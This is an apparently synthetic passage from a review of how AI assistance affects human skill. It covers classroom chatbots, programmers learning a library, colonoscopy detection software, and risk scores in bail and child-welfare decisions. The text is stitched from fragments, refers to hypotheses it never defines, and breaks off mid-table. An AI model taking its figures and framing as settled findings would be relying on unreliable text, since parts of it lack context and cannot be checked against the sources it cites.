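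In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board. Pupils then practised, and afterwards sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. The school had already placed pupils in ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot, built on GPT-4, that worked much like ChatGPT. The rest had a guided tutor, built on the same model and instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Teachers had given this tutor correct solutions, common mistakes and advice on how to respond to those mistakes.

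| Kind of practice | Average practice mark (of 100) | Average exam mark (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28 | 32 |
| Open chatbot | 42 (48% higher) | 27 (17% lower) |
| Guided tutor | 65 (127% higher) | 32 (no clear difference) |

These marks combine the average for pupils without AI with the researchers' estimates of each tool's effect. The 17% fall in the exam is only five marks, but the result is more convincing than that of the fraction experiments. The pupils were learning material from their own course, and both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades, so they had a reason to try when the chatbot was gone.

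The change from practising on laptops to exam conditions is unlikely to explain the loss, because pupils with the guided tutor also used laptops and did about as well as pupils with textbooks.

The guided tutor's result supports neither H3 nor H4, the prediction that support raises unaided performance. Pupils more than doubled their practice marks with the tutor but did no better in the exam than pupils who had practised from a book. The estimated effect on exam performance was −0.4 marks, with a standard error of 1.3, so a true gain of more than about two marks is unlikely.

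Pupils misjudged how much they had learned. Those with the open chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work, reports that even high-achieving pupils were too optimistic about what they had learned. The tools also narrowed the spread of marks during practice, but not in the exam. A teacher who looked only at the practice work would therefore have thought weaker pupils were catching up.

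### Do people keep a system's mistakes?

Besides losing skill, people who use a faulty system might learn its errors. If fraud software consistently flags night-time payments as suspicious, an investigator who has used it for a year might still suspect them after the bank has switched the software off.

The Turkish experiment offers a partial test of this, because the open chatbot was often wrong. When the researchers repeatedly asked it for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. It made logical errors in 42% of its replies and arithmetic errors in 8%. It got some problems wrong far more often than others, so Bastani and colleagues could check whether pupils later did worse on exam problems that resembled the ones it had got wrong.

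On practice problems that the chatbot always solved, pupils who had it scored 36 marks more than pupils who didn't. On problems where it always made a logical error, that advantage shrank by 45 marks, so they scored lower than pupils without it. In the exam, the same errors had an estimated effect of only 3 marks, which could easily have been zero. The estimated effect of arithmetic errors was 10 marks, which was also not statistically significant at the 5% level.

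So pupils seem to have copied the chatbot's mistakes into their practice work, but it isn't clear that they repeated them in the exam. Bastani and colleagues infer that the main harm came from using the chatbot as a "crutch". When the estimates are multiplied by how often each kind of mistake occurred, the chatbot's errors account for about two of the five and a half lost marks, and something else, such as copying instead of practising, accounts for the rest. This split favours their inference, but none of the figures is precise enough to rule out a different one.

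A chatbot that fails differently on each problem also gives people little to absorb. A consistent bias, like the one about night payments, might be easier to pick up because people see it in every case. Opinions may be a closer parallel, and Liu and colleagues cite *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) among work on how AI can influence personal beliefs. To test judgement directly, researchers would give people a system with a known slant, take it away, and look for the same slant in their unaided decisions. If it appeared, H6 would be more worrying, because users of one system would still share its errors after they stopped using it.

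### Programmers learning a new library

Workers also have to learn while they produce something, and they rarely have a teacher. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools.

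The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks, including writing a timer that kept printing the seconds while other functions ran. All had instructions and could search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution. The researchers asked everyone to work as fast as possible, then gave them a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

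The programmers with the assistant scored about 50% on the quiz, and those without it scored about 65%. Shen and Tamkin describe the difference as 17%, and Anthropic's account of the study gives averages of 50% and 67%, but the paper also reports a difference of 4.15 points on the 27-point quiz, which is 15% of the total. The programmers with the assistant were only about two minutes faster on average, which could be due to chance. However, all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without it ran out of time.

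The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. This makes sense, because the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and the typical programmer with it ran into one. Fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio worked. This fits the idea of desirable difficulties. It also matters for the usual plan of having people check what the machine writes, because checking requires the skill that suffered most. However, the researchers hadn't planned this breakdown in advance, and it divides a small study into smaller pieces.

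In the *Nature* article *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston, who describes such workers as "borrowing skills from the AI". Unlike the Turkish pupils, the programmers seem to have had some idea that this was happening. Those with the assistant reported learning less than the others did, and some said afterwards that they had been lazy or wished they had paid more attention.

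Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted 24 of the assistant's users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
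| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged 33%, and the other 12 averaged 69%, about the same as programmers without AI. Shen and Tamkin conclude that the more thoughtful ways of using AI preserve learning. This may be right, but the programmers chose their own approach. Those who kept asking AI to fix the same code may already have been struggling with it, and curious or capable programmers were probably more likely to ask about concepts. If so, the 12 who averaged 69% should be compared with the more capable half of the programmers without AI, who presumably scored above their group's average. The 69% therefore doesn't show that they learned as much as they would have without AI. The 86% is very weak evidence because it comes from only two people.

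Some programmers retyped the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer and did no better on the quiz. This small finding suggests that extra effort helps only if it involves some thought about the code.

The trial lasted about an hour, and the quiz came immediately after the tasks. Participants received a flat fee and might never need Trio again, so they had less reason to learn it than someone whose new employer uses it. Shen and Tamkin didn't test newer tools that carry out whole tasks by themselves. They expect larger losses from these tools because the user doesn't even have to work out what to ask, which is plausible.

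In Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies on one online platform, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after receiving stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. If some participants in the unaided groups of other online experiments also secretly use AI, the measured difference between the aided and unaided groups will probably be smaller than the true one.

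Another well-known 2025 study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. Liu and colleagues list both it and Shen and Tamkin's trial among studies limited by small samples. Brain recordings also can't replace a withdrawal test. A writer whose brain is less active while a chatbot does the writing may simply be doing less work, which doesn't tell us whether she can still write well without it the next day.

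### Putting a price on help

In most of these experiments, people either have the system or they don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) also varied the cost of asking for help, which let them influence how often people used it without instructing them.

The analysis covered 124 people who solved puzzles by arranging six objects in the one order that satisfied five rules, such as one object coming before another. Participants solved puzzles alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, and then alone again. Those with help could ask for the correct position of one object, chosen at random. Some paid 0.1 points per request and others 0.18. A solved puzzle earned one point, and points were worth money. The last phase paid the most per puzzle, so people had a reason to keep trying.

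| Condition | Average requests for help | Gain in correct objects per minute | Final time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help available | – | 1.95 | 92 seconds |
| Expensive help | 3.33 | 1.66 | 87 seconds |
| Cheap help | 6.67 | 1.32 | 112 seconds |

All three groups became better at the puzzles on average, so none lost skill overall. People with cheap help improved about a third less than people with none. This is the order that H3 predicts, but the evidence is weak because the differences in requests and gains pass only a lenient test, which allows a 10% risk of a false alarm and looks for an effect in one direction only. At the end, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap help were clearly slower, taking about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people who had been offered none.

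One reason for the weak result is that many people ignored the help. Wu and colleagues counted 75 participants who never made a request. Of these, 42 were in the group with no help available, and the other 33 were about 40% of the people who could have asked for it. The averages for the two groups with help therefore include many people who worked alone, which dilutes any effect on those who used it.

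Wu and colleagues also measured the share of time each person worked alone before asking for help. People with a larger share improved more, while the number of requests was unrelated to improvement once the researchers controlled for initial ability. In their statistical model, each extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster solutions at the end. If that relationship is causal, an investigator could ask for help as often as she likes, provided she thinks about the case first. But participants chose how long to try, and people who enjoy puzzles would probably both try for longer and improve more.

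The experiment also shows that assisted work is a poor guide to unaided skill. When Wu and colleagues used performance in the middle phase to predict performance in the last one, their forecasts were too high for people who had asked for help and too low for people who hadn't. Employers make the same kind of forecast when they promote someone based on work done with AI.

### When people come out ahead

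Some studies have found that people learn more with assistance. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* compared hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors and no help among 274 participants in four areas of mathematics. The learning gain was 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% with no help. ChatGPT's hints also produced larger gains than the tutors' hints in every area, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

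Differences between the comparison groups probably explain part of why machine-written hints helped here while the guided tutor in Turkey, which also gave hints, added nothing. The Turkish pupils without AI had just watched a teacher solve examples and had a textbook open beside them. In the study of machine-written hints, the people without help barely improved through practice alone, so almost any decent explanation would have taught them more than they could work out themselves.

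The simple model of skill and delegation allowed for H4 in this situation, where practice alone has stopped helping. A tool that explains cases should therefore help less in a bank where trainees sit beside experienced investigators than in one where they sit alone with a manual. In the first bank, the tool might even do harm if it replaces conversations with colleagues.

A study of customer-support workers had a similar result. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, describes how 5,172 agents at one firm began to receive suggested replies during live chats. They resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the system went down, agents who had been using it kept some of the improvement. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best performers, as one would expect from observational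 learning. The outages showed how agents worked without the tool, but the firm didn't assign the tool or the outages at random, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

Tsipursky suggests that these agents learned because they could revise a suggestion, see how the customer reacted and use the lesson on the next call. A pupil who copies a solution gets no such feedback. But the agents and pupils also differed in age, task and length of exposure, among other things, and neither study tested this explanation against the alternatives.

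In other cases the benefit disappears with the tool. Shen and Tamkin cite a study of short writing tasks, such as performance reviews, in which people did better with generative AI but no better on later tasks they did alone. In another study they cite, consultants without technical training could do data science with AI but lost the ability when it was taken away, so its researchers compared the tool to an exoskeleton. These results count against H4 but don't support H3, because people returned to their starting level rather than falling below it. That may be good enough for a consultant who will always have the tool and never wanted to be a data scientist.

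The experiments therefore give fairly good support to one form of H3, that people who get finished answers while practising often learn less than people who practise alone. The experiments give almost no evidence on whether experts forget what they already know, the concern behind the colonoscopy studies, because such forgetting takes longer than an hour. H4 has support where the alternative was little or no instruction, but the best classroom test found no benefit.

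### Which features make the difference

Of the features a designer or manager could change, the one with the best evidence is whether the system gives away the answer, because Bastani and colleagues assigned classes to either a chatbot that gave answers or a tutor that gave only hints. But the tutor also had correct solutions from the teachers, while the chatbot was wrong half the time. An experiment could separate the effect of giving answers from the effect of accuracy by adding a chatbot that gives answers and is always right, and a tutor that gives hints and is sometimes wrong. Wu and colleagues cite a related experiment in chess, where the effects of assistance depended on whether it recommended an action or only directed players' attention to something. Fraud software could likewise direct attention by marking the login records without labeling the case an account takeover.

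Researchers have also randomized the cost of asking, but the result from the logic puzzles was uncertain. A small charge or delay is practical because an employer can impose it without monitoring how people think. But it could discourage a struggling trainee from asking when she cannot get further alone, so it may be best to let novices ask without any charge or delay.

The practices most often recommended to users have weaker support. Asking for hints, asking about concepts, requesting an explanation and trying alone before seeking help were each associated with better unaided results in at least one of these experiments. But participants chose whether to do these things, and comparisons based on such choices can mislead, as the results for people who ignored Liu and colleagues' assistant show. Researchers could easily assign the practices instead, for example by preventing a chatbot from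 writing code for half of the programmers, or by locking it for the first three minutes of each puzzle for half of the participants.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that the effect of generative AI did not differ significantly by discipline, type of task, length of use, platform or model version. These features may still matter, since a pooled analysis can miss real differences among varied studies. But the result gives a university little reason to expect students to learn more just because it replaces one chatbot with a newer one.

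None of these experiments tested the gradual withdrawal of help that scaffolding theory depends on. Liu and colleagues removed their assistant all at once, and the Turkish pupils went straight from the tutor to an exam. A trainee who had to do slightly more of the work herself with each case might learn from the early help without coming to depend on it. She might also turn to a chatbot on her phone for the missing help, so a bank running such a trial would need to check for that.

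## Endoscopists before, during and after computer-aided detection

Researchers have measured how well physicians who have worked with detection software find growths in the bowel during colonoscopy without it. These studies provide evidence on whether professionals lose a skill they have practised for decades. A Polish study found that performance fell, a Norwegian study found no lasting change, and a Japanese study found that some physicians kept improving.

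In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back slowly while inspecting the lining on a screen. She is looking for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer and which she can usually remove during the examination. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a single examination misses about 26% of adenomas. Some never appear on the screen, while others appear but the endoscopist doesn't recognise them.

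Computer-aided detection helps only with adenomas that appear on the screen. The software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The endoscopist still steers the camera, decides whether the box contains a real polyp, and removes it.

The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate:

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma ÷ all her colonoscopies

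Patients of endoscopists with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. International guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives the current American target as 35%. But a tiny adenoma raises the rate as much as a large one, and the rate depends heavily on who the patients are, since older people and men have more adenomas.

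Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomized trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7% with the software and 36.7% without it. Much of the gain comes from very small polyps, and *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a 2026 review, notes that nobody yet knows whether finding more of these prevents deaths.

### A fall at four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced computer-aided detection software in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres were in a randomized trial, so the software was on some days and off others. The researchers compared 795 procedures from about three months before the software arrived with 648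 unaided procedures from the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the software in place, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points. The data are reasonably compatible with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 points (the 95% confidence interval). After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma (procedures with one divided by procedures without) were about 31% lower in the later period (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

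Omer Ahmad of University College London, who had no part in the study, described it as "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Scimex's press release *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*).

### Could the patients have been different?

The patients' recorded characteristics don't explain the fall. The later group contained more men, which should have raised the detection rate. Its median age was 59 instead of 62, but this matters little. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6 points.

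Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the later period, with and without the software, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the researchers didn't know why 37% of all patients had been referred. Zhou adds that the study has no data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect detection considerably.

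The procedures with the software provide a partial check. In the later period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided a few months before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit, because the endoscopists in them may have performed worse than usual without it.

But the same figure also fits a simpler explanation, that the later patients had fewer adenomas and the endoscopists' skill had not changed. In a randomized trial, this software raised the detection rate by about a fifth, so a rate of 25.3% with the software would imply about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% the endoscopists achieved. The figure therefore can't show whether the endoscopists or the patients had changed.

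A few endoscopists may also account for much of the fall. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 points instead of 6. There is no obvious reason why the software would affect women more, so the difference probably reflects something about those five people, their patients or the centres where they worked.

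The size of the fall also varied by centre. Calculated from the published counts, rates fell from 39.7% to 27.6% and from 29.4% to 21.0% at the two centres with the highest initial rates, but by only 3.8 and 0.8 percentage points at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the centres with the highest initial rates fell most, but it explains the fall in the average of all four less well.

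The 1,443 procedures provide less information than one might expect from their number, because so much depends on a few endoscopists. The researchers' statistical model accounted for differences in how many adenomas the endoscopists found, but it doesn't appear to have accounted for differences in how much the software affected them. If it didn't, the interval around 0.69 is probably too narrow. Sánchez classes the result as a "signal", his term for a finding that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations.

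### Before, during and after in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without computer-aided detection, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study, so the disagreement between the two studies is not one between rival research groups.

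Pedersen and colleagues counted the procedures in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp she judged to be 5 mm or larger. Norway's quality registry uses this measure because it correlates with the adenoma detection rate and doesn't require a laboratory result.

| Endoscopists | Before | With the software | After | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
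| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The inexperienced endoscopists found more while they had the software, with an odds ratio of 1.43 (1.11 to 1.84) after adjustment for their patients. Almost none of this gain lasted afterwards, when the odds ratio was 1.03 after accounting for which endoscopists did the procedures. The group's overall detection rate kept more than half of the gain, largely because the better detectors did more of the procedures in the last phase. Three of the seven endoscopists, all with below-average starting rates, did 25 or fewer procedures in that phase. If every endoscopist had kept exactly her starting rate, the group would still have reached 35.8%.

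The software could have affected their learning even though no change was found. For the inexperienced group, the first and last phases were on average 17 months apart, and people at that stage might have improved in that time without the software. If so, finding no change means they missed out on that improvement. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, and they found no significant effect of time in their own data. The study had no group that never used the software, so it can't show whether the inexperienced group would have improved without it.

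### How far the two results conflict

Only the experienced Norwegian endoscopists are comparable to the Polish ones. Their odds ratio was 0.93, and the lower end of its interval, 0.76, is above the Polish estimate of 0.69. From the Norwegian rate of 28.3%, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall to about 23.1%. The Norwegian study therefore gives some evidence against a fall of 6 percentage points on its own measure, but it is compatible with a fall of 5.

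The two intervals also overlap. An odds ratio of 0.8, which would lower a rate of 28.4% to about 24%, is compatible with both studies. A rough test of the difference between 0.69 and 0.93 gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance. The two studies therefore don't settle whether deskilling occurred. The true effect could be a moderate fall that the Polish study overestimated and the Norwegian study was too small to detect, or there could be no effect.

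This comparison wrongly treats the two measures as interchangeable. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both Polish periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per procedure. The fall in Poland therefore probably came mostly from smaller or less abnormal adenomas, and the Norwegian measure excludes anything under 5 mm. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which the software raised detection of adenomas of 5 mm or less from 26.5% to 33.7%. If endoscopists rely on the software mainly to find these small adenomas, they may lose the habit of looking for them without it, and the Norwegian study would have missed most of that loss.

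The 6-point fall would then matter less to patients than it might seem to, because very small adenomas rarely become dangerous. It would still support H3, the prediction that people lose the ability to do what a system does for them.

### Three years at a Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single centre that installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms. From 2021 to 2023, the centre's endoscopists worked both with and without the software. The researchers matched 2,356 patients from rooms with the software to 2,356 from rooms without it, based on their recorded characteristics. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part, none of them novices.

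The researchers divided the endoscopists into high detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of procedures before the software arrived, and low detectors. They tracked each group with a cumulative sum, a running score that rises with successes and falls with failures, so a change in its slope indicates a change in performance. In the rooms without the software, high detectors improved over the three years and low detectors showed no significant change. Regression to the mean can't explain the high detectors' improvement, since it would have lowered their detection rates.

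*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a 2025 editorial about the study, treats this as the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It contrasts the result with the fall in the Polish study and wrongly describes that fall as largest among less experienced endoscopists, since the Polish study included only experienced ones. The editorial also mentions that the Japanese research team included developers of the software.

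The result makes a steady decline over years less likely. It is weaker evidence against a quick drop when a centre starts using the software, because the running score follows changes over time. It also doesn't show that the software caused the improvement, since high detectors might have improved just as much over three years at a centre without it.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter published in February 2026, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same data. In the rooms without the software, endoscopists found significantly more adenomas of 6 mm or larger, more adenomas with severe abnormalities and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter proposes that the software's boxes draw endoscopists' attention to trivial growths, so that they miss important ones.

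If this is right, the adenoma detection rate could rise while the examination gets worse. But the doubling in cancers is so large that it raises doubts about the comparison. The centre didn't assign patients to rooms at random, and matching can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If staff tended to send patients with suspicious symptoms to the rooms without the software, more cancers would turn up there regardless of how carefully endoscopists looked. Randomized trials avoid this problem. In those that Zhou cites, endoscopists found advanced growths more often with the software than without it (12.7% of procedures versus 11.5%, across 22 studies with more than 19,000 patients).

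The letter's claim also concerns what endoscopists miss while the software is on, so it has more to do with automation bias than with lost skill. Automation bias also appears in experiments that give physicians wrong advice.

### Lost skill or reduced attention

The studies measured unaided performance at different points in the endoscopists' use of the software.

| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
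| When endoscopists worked unaided | On days between assisted ones | Before the software arrived and after it had gone | In some rooms, while others had the software |
| What counted as a success | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of 5 mm or more | An adenoma of any size |
| Length of study | 6 months | About 3½ years | 3 years |
| Comparison | The same people before the software | The same people before the software | The trend after installation |

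Pedersen and colleagues think the first row may explain the conflict. The Polish endoscopists were still using the software on other days, so its influence was probably stronger than in Norway, where endoscopists had permanently stopped using it. On this view, the harm disappears some time after people stop using the software. But the Japanese endoscopists were also still using the software elsewhere, and their unaided detection did not decline over time. If this explanation is right, something else must have protected them.

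The Polish endoscopists' limited exposure to computer-aided detection also suggests that they had not forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. The study included 734 assisted procedures, or about 39 per endoscopist, though screening procedures outside the analysis would add some. So few procedures are unlikely to have erased decades of practice. The experienced Norwegians averaged 181 assisted procedures each and showed no clear loss. If skill faded in proportion to the work people hand over, they should have lost more than the Poles.

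A change in attention is more plausible because it can happen quickly. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that people who get used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less across the screen when the software was on, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected help from a computer. Neither experiment tested experienced endoscopists on days when they knew they would have no computer help.

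Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they suggest that endoscopists who can rely on the boxes may spend less effort scanning each image and more exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that people need when the software is absent or wrong. The Polish data can't be used to test this idea because they include no measure of how well the endoscopists did the other parts of the job.

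Van de Sande and colleagues recommend preserving those abilities by scheduling periods of work with the software off. But the Polish centres already had such periods, because the software was off on some days for the trial and endoscopists did nearly half of their later procedures without it. If the Polish fall is real, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it, at least within three months. Endoscopists might also need to know their unaided detection rate, which van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit separately.

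The experienced Norwegians may also have lost nothing because they never relied on the software. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues mention that some endoscopists disliked its sound and found its false alarms tiring. According to the theory of technology dominance, a tool that experts mostly ignore should do them little harm. If so, the Norwegian result is reassuring about those six people but provides little evidence about experts who depend on such a tool.

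None of the three studies had a concurrent comparison group that never had the software. In Poland, such a group could have shown whether detection also fell at centres where only the screening programme had changed. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their study as hypothesis-generating and say that trials are needed to find out whether the effect is real. The Polish result is a good reason to test H3 among experienced professionals, but it is not strong enough to establish it.

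### Trainees who learned with the software

The best colonoscopy result for H4, the prediction that decision support raises unaided performance, comes from endoscopists who trained with computer-aided detection software. Orzeszko and colleagues compared six endoscopists who trained at one Polish centre, three with the software and three without. Training required at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined each endoscopist's first 1,000 unaided procedures after training.

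| Result without the software | Trained with it | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Detection rate for sessile lesions | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Detection rate for advanced adenomas | 5.1% | 4.6% |
| Time spent withdrawing the camera | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

The difference in advanced adenomas could easily be chance, but the difference in sessile lesions is interesting because these growths are often flat and hard to see. Orzeszko and colleagues think the software's many false alarms may have helped. A trainee who has to check every box the software draws may develop a habit of examining the bowel carefully, and keep it when working without the software. The longer withdrawal times fit this idea, though the researchers had no withdrawal time recorded for 38% of the procedures.

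Computer-aided detection software draws a box to show a trainee where to look, but she still has to judge what she sees, and a supervisor can correct her. The Turkish pupils' chatbot, by contrast, solved their mathematics problems for them. Endoscopists who trained with the software may have got more practice at recognising polyps, because it pointed out ones they would otherwise have missed.

But the study compares three endoscopists trained with the software with three others. Its 95% interval for the difference in adenoma detection, 2.9 to 7.6 points, comes from treating 6,000 patients as independent, which ignores how much endoscopists differ. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a gap of 5 points between two groups of three is unremarkable. Even a clean split, with all three endoscopists in one group doing better than all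 three in the other, would occur one time in ten if the software made no difference. The trainees also had different mentors, and nobody measured their skill at the start.

The inexperienced Norwegians are a better test in one respect, because Pedersen and colleagues compared each endoscopist with her own earlier performance. These endoscopists found more polyps with the software but kept almost none of the gain afterwards. However, they had done at least 100 colonoscopies before they got the software, and then used it for an average of only 93. The Polish trainees had it from the start and probably used it for several hundred procedures. The software may help people who haven't yet formed their habits and do little for those who have, but with so few endoscopists, the difference may just as well come from who happened to take part.

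## Records from courts, agencies, firms and contest sites

The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies compared one period with another, so differences between the patients could explain part of the results. Some records from courts, agencies and firms allow a cleaner comparison, because people had the system for some cases and not for others, for reasons unrelated to the case. In some places researchers chose those cases at random, and in others a software fault or an outage had much the same effect.

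### A judge who saw the score in half of the cases

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a "signature bond", which needs no deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial there of the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond. The researchers had a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in randomly chosen cases.

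The table uses the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published for 1,891 cases.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the formula recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25% | 26% |

The recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. This evidence from a real court supports H1, the prediction that advice shifts judgement towards it, though the effect was weak. The overall share of cash bail barely moved because the judge became harsher on one group and more lenient on the other. A county that tracked only this share would have concluded that the judge ignored the formula.

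Finding out whether the decisions got better is harder, because nobody learns what a person who had to post bail would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and random assignment solves part of it. In an invented example, the judge gives signature bonds to 75 out of 100 people in each group. Without the recommendation, 15 of the 75 commit a new crime, and with it, 12 do. Because the groups were formed at random, about the same number in each would have offended if everyone had received a signature bond. With the recommendation, the judge must have required bail from about three more future offenders and three fewer people who would have stayed out of trouble. That makes about six fewer mistakes per hundred cases, even though nobody knows how many mistakes the judge made in total.

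In the real data, the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The judge also did not reliably override the right recommendations. But the net change in agreement was only about one case in eighteen, so accuracy had little room to rise or fall.

The formula alone would have done worse than the judge, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and would have required it from more people who didn't need it than the judge did. This comparison depends on how bad one considers each mistake. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, suggests that the recommendations are too severe unless a county considers missed court dates and new crimes serious enough. It also found tentative signs that the formula made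 the judge more lenient towards women whatever their risk, and stricter towards men the formula rated as risky.

The same judge decided both kinds of case, which could hide a larger effect. A judge who has seen hundreds of recommendations may learn which factors the formula uses and apply them when there is no recommendation, which would make the two groups more alike. The results also come from interim data and, in effect, from one person. They don't seem unusual, however. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

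### Call screeners who saw wrong scores

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its child-abuse hotline staff, who decide which reports to investigate, a risk score from 1 to 20 for most of the families reported. A fault in the county's system entered zeros for some facts about some families, so the screen sometimes showed the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether staff had treated the wrong ones differently. The fault had created something like an unplanned seeded-error experiment, although most of the errors were small.

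The staff did pay attention to the score. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. Reports whose correct score for the risk of a child ending up in care was at least 18 had a 58% chance of being investigated before the change and a 71% chance afterwards. A new rule probably contributed to this increase. When the screen showed a score that high, it also showed a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

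| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15, when the correct score was higher | Almost 60% |
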